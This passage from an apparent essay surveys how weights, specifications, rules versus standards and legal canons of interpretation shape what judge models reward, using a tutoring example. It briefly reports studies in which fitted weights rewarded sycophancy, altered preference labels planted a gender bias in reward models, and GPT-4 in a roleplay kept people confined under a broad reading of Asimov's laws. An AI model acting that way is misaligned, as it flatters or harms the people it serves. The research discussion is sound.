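fit the counts as closely as possible, where $\sigma$ again turns a gap between scores into a probability. In the Anthropic data, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low, which is unsurprising in data collected to reduce harm. No principle won every conflict, so a simple ordered list would not reproduce the annotators' choices.

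Reward models that the team trained on these labels learned much of this ordering. On the Anthropic data, they ranked 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used without further training, differed on 35% and 37% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3 differed on 53%. An operator who replaces human annotators with one of these models therefore changes which principles tend to take priority, even if the list of principles stays the same.

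The ordering did not carry over to the policy models. Llama-3 8B's priorities differed from the annotators' on 69% of pairs of principles before training on the reward model's scores and 71% after. Mistral-7B went from 39% to 44%. These changes are within the margin of error, so the training apparently did nothing to align the models' priorities with the annotators'. But the team measured this by having the trained models compare responses, not by examining what they wrote. On the Anthropic data, Llama-3 8B went against a consensus of the principles about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance, so its results may only reflect that it was bad at comparing responses.

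The human annotators also went against a consensus, in 29% of such cases in the Anthropic data and 14% in the Peking data. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong because the annotators were not working from these 21 principles. They may have had good reasons that the list omits, or GPT-4o may have misjudged which response fit a principle better. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but its own judgments defined the consensus.

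### Specifications that conflict with themselves

AI companies now write long specifications of how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where these specifications don't settle what a model should do. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, the user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Doing as the user asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

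The process produced more than 410,000 requests, and the analysis of disagreement covers a varied subset of over 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

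Disagreement between companies doesn't show that any one specification is flawed, because the companies may want different things. A narrower test avoids this problem by comparing five OpenAI models, all subject to OpenAI's published specification. The team had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check the models' answers against it. A majority of the checkers faulted all five answers in only 0.7% of cases when the answers were similar, but in 9.7% when the models disagreed most. If five quite different answers all break the specification, there may be no answer that satisfies it. For example, the team found that the specification's instruction to assume good intentions clashed with its safety restrictions on requests that could serve either research or harm, so a model would break one or the other whether it helped or refused.

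The specification also had gaps. A user asked how to build tools for self-defence, and all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The checkers passed all the responses, so the specification gave no basis for preferring the more useful refusals. Training that used such a check as its only reward would not favour them either.

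The three checkers agreed only moderately. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet faulted 48% of answers while o3 faulted 36%. A company that used one of them to enforce its specification would let that model decide many of the close cases. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The requests are also deliberately difficult, so the figures overstate how often an ordinary conversation would run into a conflict. Still, Zhang and colleagues show that a long specification can leave many trade-offs to whoever applies it.

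### Writing the weights down

The obvious remedy is to state the premise. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tests this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety, and also named an overall winner. A rule that picks a winner only when no criterion favours the other chatbot settled 78% of 30,425 comparisons. Adding the premise that each criterion carries between 20% and 40% of the weight settled another 756, all of them conflicts of three criteria against one. Where the person had named an overall winner, these new verdicts contradicted that choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the first rule's verdicts.

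A second version changed the limits so that trust and safety could carry up to 55% of the weight and each of the other criteria up to 40%. In 238 of the 756 conflicts, safety disagreed with all three other criteria. Because its weight could now exceed half, those comparisons became undecided again, while the other 518 had the same winners as before. Anyone who reads the limits can see and dispute this special treatment of safety, which is impossible when a judge makes the same trade-off without disclosing it.

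Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) went further in *From Constitutions to Control* and trained models with a reward that was an explicitly weighted sum of scores on separate criteria. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in the experiments. Before training each model, they had it rank sets of responses according to the constitution, and took as starting weights those that best predicted its rankings.

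The team edited selected weights, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed set, and trained Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B to imitate those responses. Rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal ones less moved all three models to the right, including on topics absent from the training data, such as abortion and gun control. At the extremes, Gemma and Qwen matched or exceeded the full political range of the existing models tested for comparison. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, because the more helpful responses to these prompts tended to be less safe.

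The edits mostly changed only what they targeted. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, although a higher weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, especially Gemma. This is fairly strong evidence that whoever sets the weights can steer a trained model. However, the method puts less pressure on the model than the reinforcement learning described earlier, because the model only imitates responses from a fixed set and cannot search for new ways to raise its score. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether the same control would hold under reinforcement learning.

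Explicit weights also revealed an unintended value. Anthropic's constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the starting weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded it. Because sycophancy had its own criterion, the team could see this and replace the reward with a penalty. The penalty made the models' ratings of a piece of writing depend substantially less on whether the user claimed to like it.

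In another experiment, the team altered preference labels to favour recommending stereotypically male jobs to men and stereotypically female jobs to women. Conventional reward models passed this bias on to the models they trained, while the rubric-based ones mostly did not, because no criterion recorded which sex a recommendation favoured. Using a fixed list of criteria therefore shifts some influence from the people who label the data to whoever writes the list.

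A weighted sum cannot express a true ban, though, because a large enough weight on other criteria can override it, as in the tutoring example. A ban needs a separate rule. Gaebler and colleagues tested something close to such a rule by giving one criterion infinite weight, so that the other criteria could only break ties.

### Whose weights?

Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that making weights visible doesn't settle whose weights to use. Several parties shaped the weights in their study. Anthropic wrote the constitution, Claude Opus 4.7 divided it into criteria, and the models in training supplied the rankings used to set the starting weights. The researchers then chose which weights to change. A reader can inspect the final weights without having a reason to accept them or the power to change them.

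One answer is to infer the weights from the choices of the people the system is meant to serve. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* reports a small trial with 80 MultiPref raters, which inferred each rater's weights from up to four conflicts the rater had already resolved. For two raters, no set of weights fitted their choices. The inferred weights settled 110 more comparisons, but where the rater had an overall preference, the verdict contradicted it 15% of the time. A few past choices seem to be a poor guide to how someone will resolve the next conflict.

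Raters also differ in how they score each criterion. The rule that allows no trade-offs contradicted a rater's overall preference only 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own scores, but 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of the other three raters for the same comparisons. So even if everyone agreed on how to combine the criteria, they would still disagree about the winner in many comparisons.

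The tutoring company faces this problem if it trains one shared model. Suppose half its teachers want at least 60% of the weight on leaving the work to the pupil and keeping to one sentence, and the other half want at least 60% on naming the operation and showing the result. No set of weights satisfies both groups. If each group asks for exactly 60%, averaging their weights gives Reply A and Reply B the same score. The company can side with one group or train two models, but it can't work out which to do from the teachers' weights.

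## Should criteria be rules or standards?

Besides setting weights, the tutoring company has to decide how precisely to word each criterion. It could ask for replies of "at most 100 words" or for replies that are "reasonably brief". Legal scholars call the first a rule and the second a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Whoever writes a rule fixes its content in advance, so whoever applies it only has to check the facts. A standard gets its content later, when a court applies it to something a person has already done. In reward modelling, this happens when the judge scores a reply. The wording therefore affects whether the company or the judge decides what counts as brief.

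### The arguments in law

A speed limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that doesn't undermine its purpose, such as driving at 65 on a dry, empty road. It is under-inclusive when it allows conduct that does, such as driving at 55 in thick fog. A court that applies the standard well avoids both mistakes, but drivers can't know beforehand exactly what speed the court will consider safe.

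Similar arguments recur across the law. In *Rules and Standards*, Schlag (1985) suggests that every argument for a rule has a ready reply. If one side says that a rule treats like cases alike, the other can say that a standard lets a court treat unlike cases differently. Kathleen Sullivan's *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992) sorts the arguments under headings such as fairness, liberty and democracy, and both sides have arguments under each. If so, no general argument will settle the matter for the tutoring company. Its answer will depend on how well it can foresee the cases and how far it trusts the judge.

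Cass Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) adds that rules go out of date as circumstances change, and that officials often stop enforcing a rule, without saying so, when it produces an absurd result.

Two US Supreme Court cases about railway crossings show how a rule can run into situations it did not foresee. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was dangerously near had to stop and get out of the vehicle. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), a line of boxcars blocked the driver's view. Getting out might not have helped him, because a train could have arrived while he walked back to his truck. Justice Cardozo's opinion limited the earlier rule and left a jury to decide whether the driver had taken reasonable care.

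### When a rule pays for itself

According to Kaplow, rules typically cost more to create than standards, because somebody has to work out their content in advance. They typically cost less to use, because under a standard people who want to comply have to work out the content themselves, and a court has to do so again afterwards.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 per use, while a standard costs 10 to draft and 4 per use. After $n$ uses, the two have cost the same when

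$$100 + n = 10 + 4n, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{100-10}{4-1} = 30$$

The rule becomes cheaper than the standard after 30 uses. By this argument, lawmakers should write rules for common situations and standards for rare ones.

With a judge model, rules and standards cost almost the same to apply. The model takes about as long to apply "reasonably brief" as "at most 100 words". If each costs exactly 1 per use, the standard remains 90 cheaper however often the judge applies it. But training applies criteria so many times that even a tiny difference can matter. If the standard costs 1.01 per use, the rule becomes cheaper after 9,000 uses. Yu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts to train a policy model with RewardAnything. If a run of that size sampled 16 answers to each prompt, a single pass would need 32,000 scores.

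Drafting also costs less now that language models write many rubrics. The largest remaining cost is probably wrong scores, meaning scores that the criterion's author would reject on seeing the case. Suppose a rule costs 100 to draft and a standard costs 10. Each wrong score costs 10, and the rule produces one in 3% of cases and the standard in 5%. If they don't differ in any other way, errors add 0.3 per use to the cost of the rule and 0.5 to the cost of the standard, so the rule costs less in total after 450 uses. If the rule is wrong in 6% of cases instead, it always costs more. The comparison now depends on whether the author foresees cases better than the judge interprets general words.

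Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard that gets its content only after they act. This argument applies poorly to training, because a policy model usually learns from the scores without reading the criteria. A rule might still help the model by making the scores more consistent. Knowing the requirements in advance is more useful to the company and its teachers, who can predict what a rule will reward before they train anything on it.

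### Would machines make the choice unnecessary?

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predicted that technology would provide the benefits of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. Lawmakers would set a complex goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands for every possible situation, which Casey and Niblett call micro-directives. For example, a driver might receive a speed for a particular bend in particular weather instead of a general limit or an instruction to drive safely.

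Rubrics for individual prompts come close to this. When a model turns one sentence from the tutoring company into criteria for each equation, the company has written a standard and the judge receives rules. But the model wrote those rules, so the model, rather than the company, decided what the sentence means for each equation. The company could read the criteria and correct them, which is an advantage over a standard that the judge applies without showing how it interprets it. That becomes impractical with as many criteria as HealthBench has, which is more than 48,000.

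Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same technology. It argues that standards can adapt to new facts but that people find it hard to predict how courts will apply them. As computers get better at searching the law and predicting decisions, standards become easier to predict and therefore more attractive. An operator can similarly test a judge model on a thousand old replies to see how long a reply can be and still count as "reasonably brief." The results apply only to that model, so the operator has to repeat the test whenever the provider retires it.

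Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2023) also favours standards. It argues that AI developers can't write if-then rules that reliably direct a system in every situation, just as the parties to a contract can't foresee every contingency. Standards let people apply a shared understanding to situations that nobody specified. Nay's *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) uses an imaginary automated financial adviser to illustrate the difficulty. The adviser takes enormous risks when told to maximise a client's wealth at retirement. Its designers then tell it to maximise the probability of a comfortable minimum, and it builds up wealth on paper that the client can't turn into cash without destroying most of its value.

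Nay proposes giving such a system a legal standard, namely a fiduciary's duty to act in another person's interests. Courts have applied this duty to so many situations that a short instruction to follow it provides a lot of guidance. To see whether language models could use it, Nay built thousands of test labels from US court opinions. OpenAI's latest model in January 2023 was right 78% of the time and a model from the company's 2020 GPT-3 paper 27%, which is worse than guessing. These models are now obsolete, and their successors presumably apply the duty better.

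A more lasting objection is that most criteria have no case law behind them. Courts have spent a long time working out what a fiduciary owes a client, but nobody has done the same for "encouraging" in a reply about algebra, so a judge model has to interpret the word using whatever associations it learned in training. Nay's argument works best for the few criteria that match an established legal duty.

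Rules also need interpretation. Nay cites a 2013 experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of simple speed limits. When their programs ran on the same driving data, the number and type of citations differed significantly. Casey and Niblett's proposal faces the same difficulty, because a machine that issues precise commands still has to settle questions that the lawmaker left open. A single judge that scores every reply would avoid the differences between programmers, but it might interpret the criteria differently than the company does.

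In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make the broader case for borrowing from law. Developers could design AI systems to comply with the law. They could also adapt legal methods of reasoning, such as canons of interpretation (general guides that courts use to choose among readings of a text), or use legal arrangements, such as the duties of agents, as a model. Kolt and colleagues contrast democratic lawmaking, which is ideally public and accountable, with the policies that AI companies write for their own models. They also point out that balancing conflicting values has long been part of law. They present legal alignment as a minimum that complements other methods.

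The content of the law would help the tutoring company very little, since no statute covers whether a tutor should show a step of algebra. The company would mainly borrow law's methods. But Kolt and colleagues attribute the advantages of legal alignment primarily to the public legitimacy of law and its institutions. When an operator writes "be reasonable", the criterion has the wording of a legal standard, but no legislature enacted it and no court applies it.

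### One criterion, written both ways

Suppose the company wants its tutor to leave as much of the thinking as possible to the pupil. It could write a rule, "The reply shows at most one completed step of working", or a standard, "The reply gives no more help than the pupil needs."

The rule works well for the pupil stuck on 3x + 5 = 20. A reply that subtracts 5 and stops at 3x = 15 passes, and one that continues to x = 5 fails. But the rule is over-inclusive. If another pupil sends three lines of working and asks where the mistake is, the most useful reply might copy out all three lines and mark the second. That reply fails because it shows three steps, even though the pupil wrote them all. The rule is also under-inclusive, because it passes "Subtract 5 to get 3x = 15, then divide 15 by 3", which shows only one completed step but leaves the pupil only the division to do.

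The company made both mistakes when it wrote the rule, and it can correct them by editing the text, for example to exempt steps that the pupil has already written. Until then, a judge that follows the rule will mark down the same kind of good reply every time. A judge might recognise that the reply is good and pass it anyway, much as Sunstein's officials ignore an absurd rule. This would help the pupil, but the company could no longer tell from its own criteria what the scores reward.

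With the standard, the judge can pass the reply that marks the mistake and fail the one that gives away the division. It can also allow more help for a nervous beginner than for a confident pupil. But the company hasn't said how much help either of them needs, so that decision depends on leanings the developer trained into the judge. A judge that tends to score fuller explanations higher may treat most pupils as needing a lot of help. By using a standard, the company may be leaving the decision to a developer that never considered tutoring and doesn't know it has this influence.

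A rule reduces this influence but doesn't remove it. The judge still has to decide whether "Subtract 5 from both sides, which leaves 3x = 15" is one step or two. If it counts choosing the operation and carrying it out separately, the rule bans the reply the company had in mind.

Adding detail doesn't necessarily return control to the company. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. The same distinction applies to criteria about length:

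| | Author fixes the content in advance | Judge settles the content when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "At most 100 words" | "Reasonably brief" |
| Detailed | "At most 60 words for a one-step equation, 100 for two steps and 150 for anything longer" | "As brief as suits the pupil's age, confidence and recent mistakes" |

The detailed rule fits more cases than the simple one, so many complaints about rules are about simple rules. The detailed standard lists what the judge should consider but doesn't set a length for any pupil. An operator who wants to keep control has to check whether the extra words determine the outcome of any case.

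### How specific should a rubric be?

Yu and colleagues found that a bare list of goals sometimes worked worse than a vague request for good responses. They also tried a principle with structured rules, which put correctness first, then detail, then formatting, and under which a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one. Of the three principles, this one produced the largest gains on the hard part of RM-Bench.

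They conclude that a principle should explain how to apply its goals as well as name them. This supports the idea that vague criteria give control to the judge. However, the structured principle is only partly a rule, because it fixes the order of priority but leaves the judge to decide which response is correct and which is more detailed. The experiment is therefore better evidence for settling trade-offs in advance than for specifying everything.

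The three principles also differ in what they ask for. The bare list names detail as a goal, but the wrong response in this test is often the more detailed one, so the list may have done badly because it misdirected the judge. The last sentence of the structured principle describes many of the test's cases almost exactly, so its success shows how well a rule can work when its author knows the cases in advance. A fairer comparison would express one preference at several levels of detail and test each version on cases its author had not anticipated. It would also need more than one judge, since another model might interpret the vague version differently.

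Other experiments give less direct evidence. Kim and colleagues found that judges gave steadier scores when they could check a summary against its source, which supports using checkable criteria, as rules often are. The rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues wrote for individual prompts helped most on HealthBench, but HealthBench also scores answers against written criteria, so it may favour a model that learned from similar ones. Neither experiment shows that a longer or stricter criterion is always better.

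### Where the comparison with law breaks down

The driver in *Pokora* could take his case to the Supreme Court, which limited a rule that had worked badly, but a pupil has no comparable appeal. If the reward model misjudges how much help pupils need, a pupil may get a worse tutor without learning that a score was responsible. An operator can review a sample of scores, but only if it chooses to, and it will look for the problems it already suspects.

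Courts also often have to give reasons. Kolt and colleagues note that in American administrative law, whether an agency's decision is lawful depends on the reasons the agency gave. A judge model can write an explanation next to its score, but Kolt and colleagues warn that current methods for explaining model outputs are often unreliable. Even an accurate explanation doesn't bind the model when it scores the next reply.

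In law, precedents can gradually turn a standard into something closer to a set of rules. *Rules Against Rulification*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, examines what happens when higher courts forbid this. The standard may fit individual cases better, but trial courts gain independence from the courts that supervise them, their decisions become less transparent, and the law looks more uniform than it is. Similarly, when a judge model applies a standard without precedents, every score refers to the same sentence, so the scoring looks consistent even if the model's reading of that sentence varies from reply to reply.

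An operator could approximate precedent by keeping a file of decided cases and showing the relevant ones to the judge. Kolt and colleagues describe early work on AI systems that use repositories of past decisions in this way. Whoever chose the cases would regain some of the control the standard had given to the judge, without writing a rule for every situation.

Another difference is that most of the conduct a law covers never reaches a court, whereas a judge model scores every reply sampled in training, and each score can change the policy model. This may remove one advantage that standards have in law. *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021) finds that when a state doesn't enforce a rule, people get a fairly clear signal that they can break it to some extent. With an unenforced standard, the signal is noisier, and people may comply because they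 are unsure. Lawmakers sometimes avoid rules partly to keep people unsure where the limit is. But training doesn't depend on the policy model being uncertain. Over tens of thousands of scores, random variation tends to average out, and the policy model learns to produce whatever the judge model usually accepts.

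## Can canons of interpretation fix what a criterion means?

An operator that cannot write a rule for every situation can instead tell the judge model how to interpret its criteria, much as canons of interpretation guide courts in reading statutes. Under one canon, for example, courts presume that a word has the same meaning throughout a text. If every judge model applied the same canons to "reasonably brief", the operator might recover some of the control it loses by using general wording.

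Courts disagree about which canons to use, largely because they disagree about how to read a law. Textualists think a court should apply the words as a reasonable reader would understand them. Purposivists think it should choose the reading that best serves the law's aim. Eskridge (2013), in *The New Textualism and Normative Canons*, argues that the two camps overlap. Almost all courts start from the text, and almost all prefer a reading that advances the law's purpose when the words allow it. The biggest practical dispute is over legislative history, such as committee reports and sponsors' statements, which can show what a legislature was trying to do. Purposivists consult it, while the newer textualists mostly ignore it.

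Constitutional AI produces no comparable record, as He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. A judge has to infer the purpose of "be encouraging" from the other criteria or from its own training. The tutoring company could help by noting why it wrote each criterion and showing the note to the judge.

In their 2012 book *Reading Law*, Antonin Scalia, then a US Supreme Court justice, and the linguist Bryan Garner endorsed 57 canons of interpretation. Scalia and Garner (2022) restate several of them. Five of the 57 matter particularly for rubrics.

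| Canon | What it directs a court to do | Possible effect in the tutoring service |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | Treat a matter as not covered if the text neither states nor reasonably implies it | A ban on stating the answer doesn't extend to generous hints |
| Whole text | Read each part in the light of the rest | "Be brief" allows longer replies if another criterion asks for an explanation of every mistake |
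| General/specific | Let the specific provision prevail if it conflicts with a general one | A teacher's "Give the answer to question 4" beats the company's "Don't give answers" |
| Absurdity | Disregard or correct a provision if the result is one that no reasonable person could approve | A reply may repeat an answer that the pupil has already found |
| Irreconcilability | Give effect to neither of two provisions that truly contradict each other and took effect together | "Always give the answer" and "Never give the answer" cancel out |

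These canons make most sense when a single legislature wrote the whole text. A rubric may have several authors, and applying a canon can then shift power between them. Under the irreconcilability canon, a teacher could cancel the company's ban on giving answers by adding a criterion that contradicts it. The judge could then reward a reply that gives the answer if it did well on the other criteria. To prevent this, the company would need a rule that its own criteria take precedence, as a constitution does over ordinary statutes.

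The absurdity doctrine is less safe than its high threshold suggests, because people disagree about what is absurd. Eskridge describes a Supreme Court case about overcrowded prisons in which Scalia urged courts to "bend every effort" to avoid reading a statute in a way that could lead to prisoners being released. Scalia called that result outrageous, but five other justices accepted it, as had all three judges in the lower court.

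### One criterion, two verdicts

The company's rubric penalises a reply that states the final answer. Suppose the pupil working on 3x + 5 = 20 receives Reply C: "Subtract 5 from both sides and divide by 3, so x is 15 ÷ 3." Does Reply C state the final answer?

Under the omitted-case canon, the reply doesn't break the criterion, because the criterion bans stating the answer and the reply never states that x is 5. A ban on leaving the pupil too little to do would be a different criterion, which the company didn't write.

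Another of Scalia and Garner's canons, the presumption against ineffectiveness, leads to the opposite verdict, that Reply C breaks the ban. It favours a reading that furthers the text's purpose, provided the words allow it. The company wants pupils to do the thinking, and the words of its ban can cover "x is 15 ÷ 3", which gives the answer as an unfinished sum.

The choice of canon greatly affects the score. With the same weights as before (2 for addressing the difficulty, 3 for leaving every step to the pupil and −5 for stating the answer), Reply C scores 0.7 under the omitted-case canon and 0.2 under the presumption against ineffectiveness. The higher score is the same as that of Reply B, which showed only the first step.

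Each canon also leaves room for argument. Under the omitted-case canon, a text covers what it reasonably implies as well as what it states, so someone could argue that a ban on stating the answer implies a ban on almost stating it. Canons are written in words too, so a judge has to interpret them as well as the criterion.

### How often judges disagree

He and colleagues tested whether canons make judges more consistent. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and rewrote each as a rule. For example, an instruction to choose the response that most supports freedom and equality became "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood." Five open models (two Qwen models, two Gemma models and Llama 3.3 70B) then judged 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. For each rule and conversation,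 a judge answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply complied.

The judges first worked on 1,000 of the conversations without any canon. For 20 of the 56 criteria, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. Disagreement reached 86% for "Your response must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" and 94% for a criterion about recognising a right to universal equality.

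Some of this disagreement probably comes from rewriting the principles. Many conversations have nothing to do with universal equality, so a judge has to decide whether a reply about spreadsheets breaks the criterion by not mentioning it. The original principles were for comparing two replies, and if both were about spreadsheets, neither would do better. So the figures may overstate how often judges would disagree when applying the original principles.

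To measure the size of the disagreement, the team used entropy. If $P(y)$ is the share of interpreters who reach verdict $y$, the entropy is

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

It is 0 when everyone agrees and, with two possible verdicts, 1 bit when they split evenly. Suppose twelve interpreters judge Reply C, and nine pass it and three fail it. Then

$$D = -(0.75 \log_2 0.75 + 0.25 \log_2 0.25) \approx 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81$$

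Five judges can't split evenly. A four-to-one split among them gives 0.72 bits, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

The team also looked at how the judges read a criterion by default. They compared verdicts on conversations where the same judge reached opposite verdicts when told to read the criterion narrowly and when told to read it broadly. Without either instruction, the judge's verdict usually matched the broad reading. All five models favored the broad reading on average, though most read a few criteria narrowly, including one about offending non-western cultural traditions. An operator who specifies no canon therefore still gets a particular style of interpretation, and a teacher who expects a literal reading may get a broader one.

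A broad reading can be less humane than a narrow one. In another of the team's examples, GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. The prompt described a deadly virus outside, so GPT-4 kept a couple shut in the lift for 16 imagined hours while they shouted and tried to force the doors.

### Giving every judge the same canon

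He and colleagues then gave all five judges the same interpretive strategy, testing twelve strategies in turn. Two were general approaches, a narrow one modelled on textualism and a broad one modelled on purposivism. The other ten came from specific canons. To save computation, the team tested only the five criteria with the highest entropy, now on all 5,000 conversations. The table gives the average entropy in bits.

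| Criterion (shortened) | No strategy | Lowest with a strategy | Highest with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
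| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad; harmonisation) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

Under negative implication, readers treat a list as complete and exclude anything missing from it. Under surplus meaning, they assume that every word adds something, and under harmonisation, they look for a reading that makes the parts of a text compatible.

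In 55 of the 60 combinations of criterion and strategy, the judges disagreed less than they had without a strategy. Entropy rose slightly in three and stayed the same, to two decimal places, in the other two. Because the team had picked the criteria with the most disagreement, some decline could have happened by chance, but the figures without a strategy were almost the same on the larger set of conversations, so the improvement seems real. Some disagreement remains, and no strategy works best on every criterion. Negative implication had the lowest entropy on two criteria and the highest on a third.

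The content of the canons may explain only part of the effect. The consistent usage canon concerns terms that appear more than once, yet it lowered the entropy of the criterion about humanity's benefit from 0.76 to 0.67, even though that criterion is a single sentence with no repeated term. Prompts with a strategy also warned the judges that many rules contain ambiguities, while the prompt without one did not. A better control would keep the warning and leave out the canon.

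Judges can also disagree for reasons unrelated to canons. In a separate test, the team had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply the different strategies to each of the 56 criteria. The criterion about universal equality, which had divided the five models most, was the most stable across strategies. Something other than the choice of strategy must have divided the models, perhaps disagreement about whether the criterion applied to an unrelated conversation.

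### Why fewer canons can mean more disagreement

He and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect more agreement. They argue that restricting interpreters to some of the strategies can't raise entropy, because it leaves them fewer to choose from. This is wrong. Suppose nine of ten available strategies pass Reply C and one fails it, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the company now permits only two strategies, one that passes the reply and one that fails it, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Entropy depends on how evenly the verdicts split, so removing strategies from the majority side can increase it.

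The team's own data support this. In an exploratory analysis, they started with the two strategies whose results disagreed most and added others one at a time. After the first four or so, further additions often lowered the entropy, so removing those strategies would raise it.

The claim does hold if only one strategy remains and it fully determines the verdict, because everyone then agrees. The experiment should have come close to this, since all five judges received the same strategy. Yet average entropy stayed between 0.40 and 0.79, so the judges must have applied it differently. He and colleagues acknowledge that models may not follow a strategy correctly.

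The experimental finding doesn't depend on the faulty argument. For these five criteria and five models, almost all of the twelve strategies reduced disagreement on average. But without a general guarantee, the tutoring company would have to test a canon on its own rubric, for instance by having several judges score old replies with and without the canon.

### Rewriting the criterion

Legislatures and government agencies often deal with a vague law by amending it. He et al. imitated this with a small model that rewrote a criterion until different readings of it led to the same verdict. Qwen2.5-32B acted as all twelve interpreters, using one strategy at a time. In one version of the method, the team repeatedly prompted the small model for new wordings and kept the one that produced the least disagreement. In the other, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement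 and a smaller one for staying close to the original text.

Entropy fell sharply on the 5,000 conversations, from 0.337 to 0.016 for a criterion about long-term risks to humanity and from 0.265 to 0.027 for one about torture, slavery and cruelty.

Some rewrites also changed what the criterion required. The original required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the low-entropy version required it not to "promote or condone" torture. A pancake recipe arguably breaks the original, since it opposes nothing, but clearly meets the low-entropy version. Another training run produced a criterion that required a response to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" torture, which the recipe clearly breaks.

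Seven people checked whether the rewrites had kept the original meaning. All seven thought the version requiring condemnation mostly kept it, and a majority said the same of the version that only forbids approval. But almost every reply that has nothing to do with torture gets opposite verdicts under the two versions. Whoever chooses between them therefore decides what the policy model will learn to do in those conversations.

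Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right. The prompting method turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that each response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. Judges may well agree about whether a response meets that requirement, but a policy model trained on it would put a song or rhyme about safety in every answer. The human reviewers almost unanimously rejected this rewrite. As He and colleagues accept, their method doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent. To check for a match, the tutoring company would have to compare the judge's verdicts with its own and with those of any teacher who had written a criterion.

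### Canons in opposing pairs

A judge that applied every canon perfectly would still have to choose which one to use. Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons*, argued that "there are two opposing canons on almost every point" and listed 28 pairs under the headings "Thrust" and "Parry". In one pair, the thrust is that naming one thing excludes others, and the parry is that a text may name a few things only as examples. Suppose a teacher writes, "The tutor may use a hint, a diagram or a question," and a reply instead works through a different equation as a model. The reply fails under the thrust and passes under the parry. Llewellyn concluded that a lawyer can't win an argument by citing a canon alone and has to persuade the court by other means, chiefly by showing that a reading makes good sense of the situation.

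Scalia and Garner respond that most of the pairs consist of a rule and its exceptions. Law & Liberty's *Scalia's Reading Law Reflects the Rise of Formalism* presents the reply that opposing canons are competing inferences from the evidence, like those a court weighs in any other dispute.

Sinclair (2006) gives the most detailed defence in *Only a Sith Thinks Like That*, which checks the first seven pairs against the cases and treatises that Llewellyn cited. Sinclair found that only one pair could seriously clash, because the canons in the other six apply under different conditions. For example, courts presume that a law creating new liabilities doesn't apply to past events, since people relied on the old law. The opposing canon allows some laws to apply to past events, but Sinclair limits it to laws that confirm what people already believed. Parliament passed such a law after a British court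 decision put many Irish marriages in doubt, declaring them valid from the beginning. This upset nobody's plans, because the couples had thought they were married all along.

Sinclair defends canons as useful summaries of good reasons, but agrees with Llewellyn that they depend on reasons outside themselves, so a judge can't apply them mechanically. Treating the teacher's list as complete makes sense only if the teacher meant it to be, and a judge that sees only the sentence can't tell whether that's the case.

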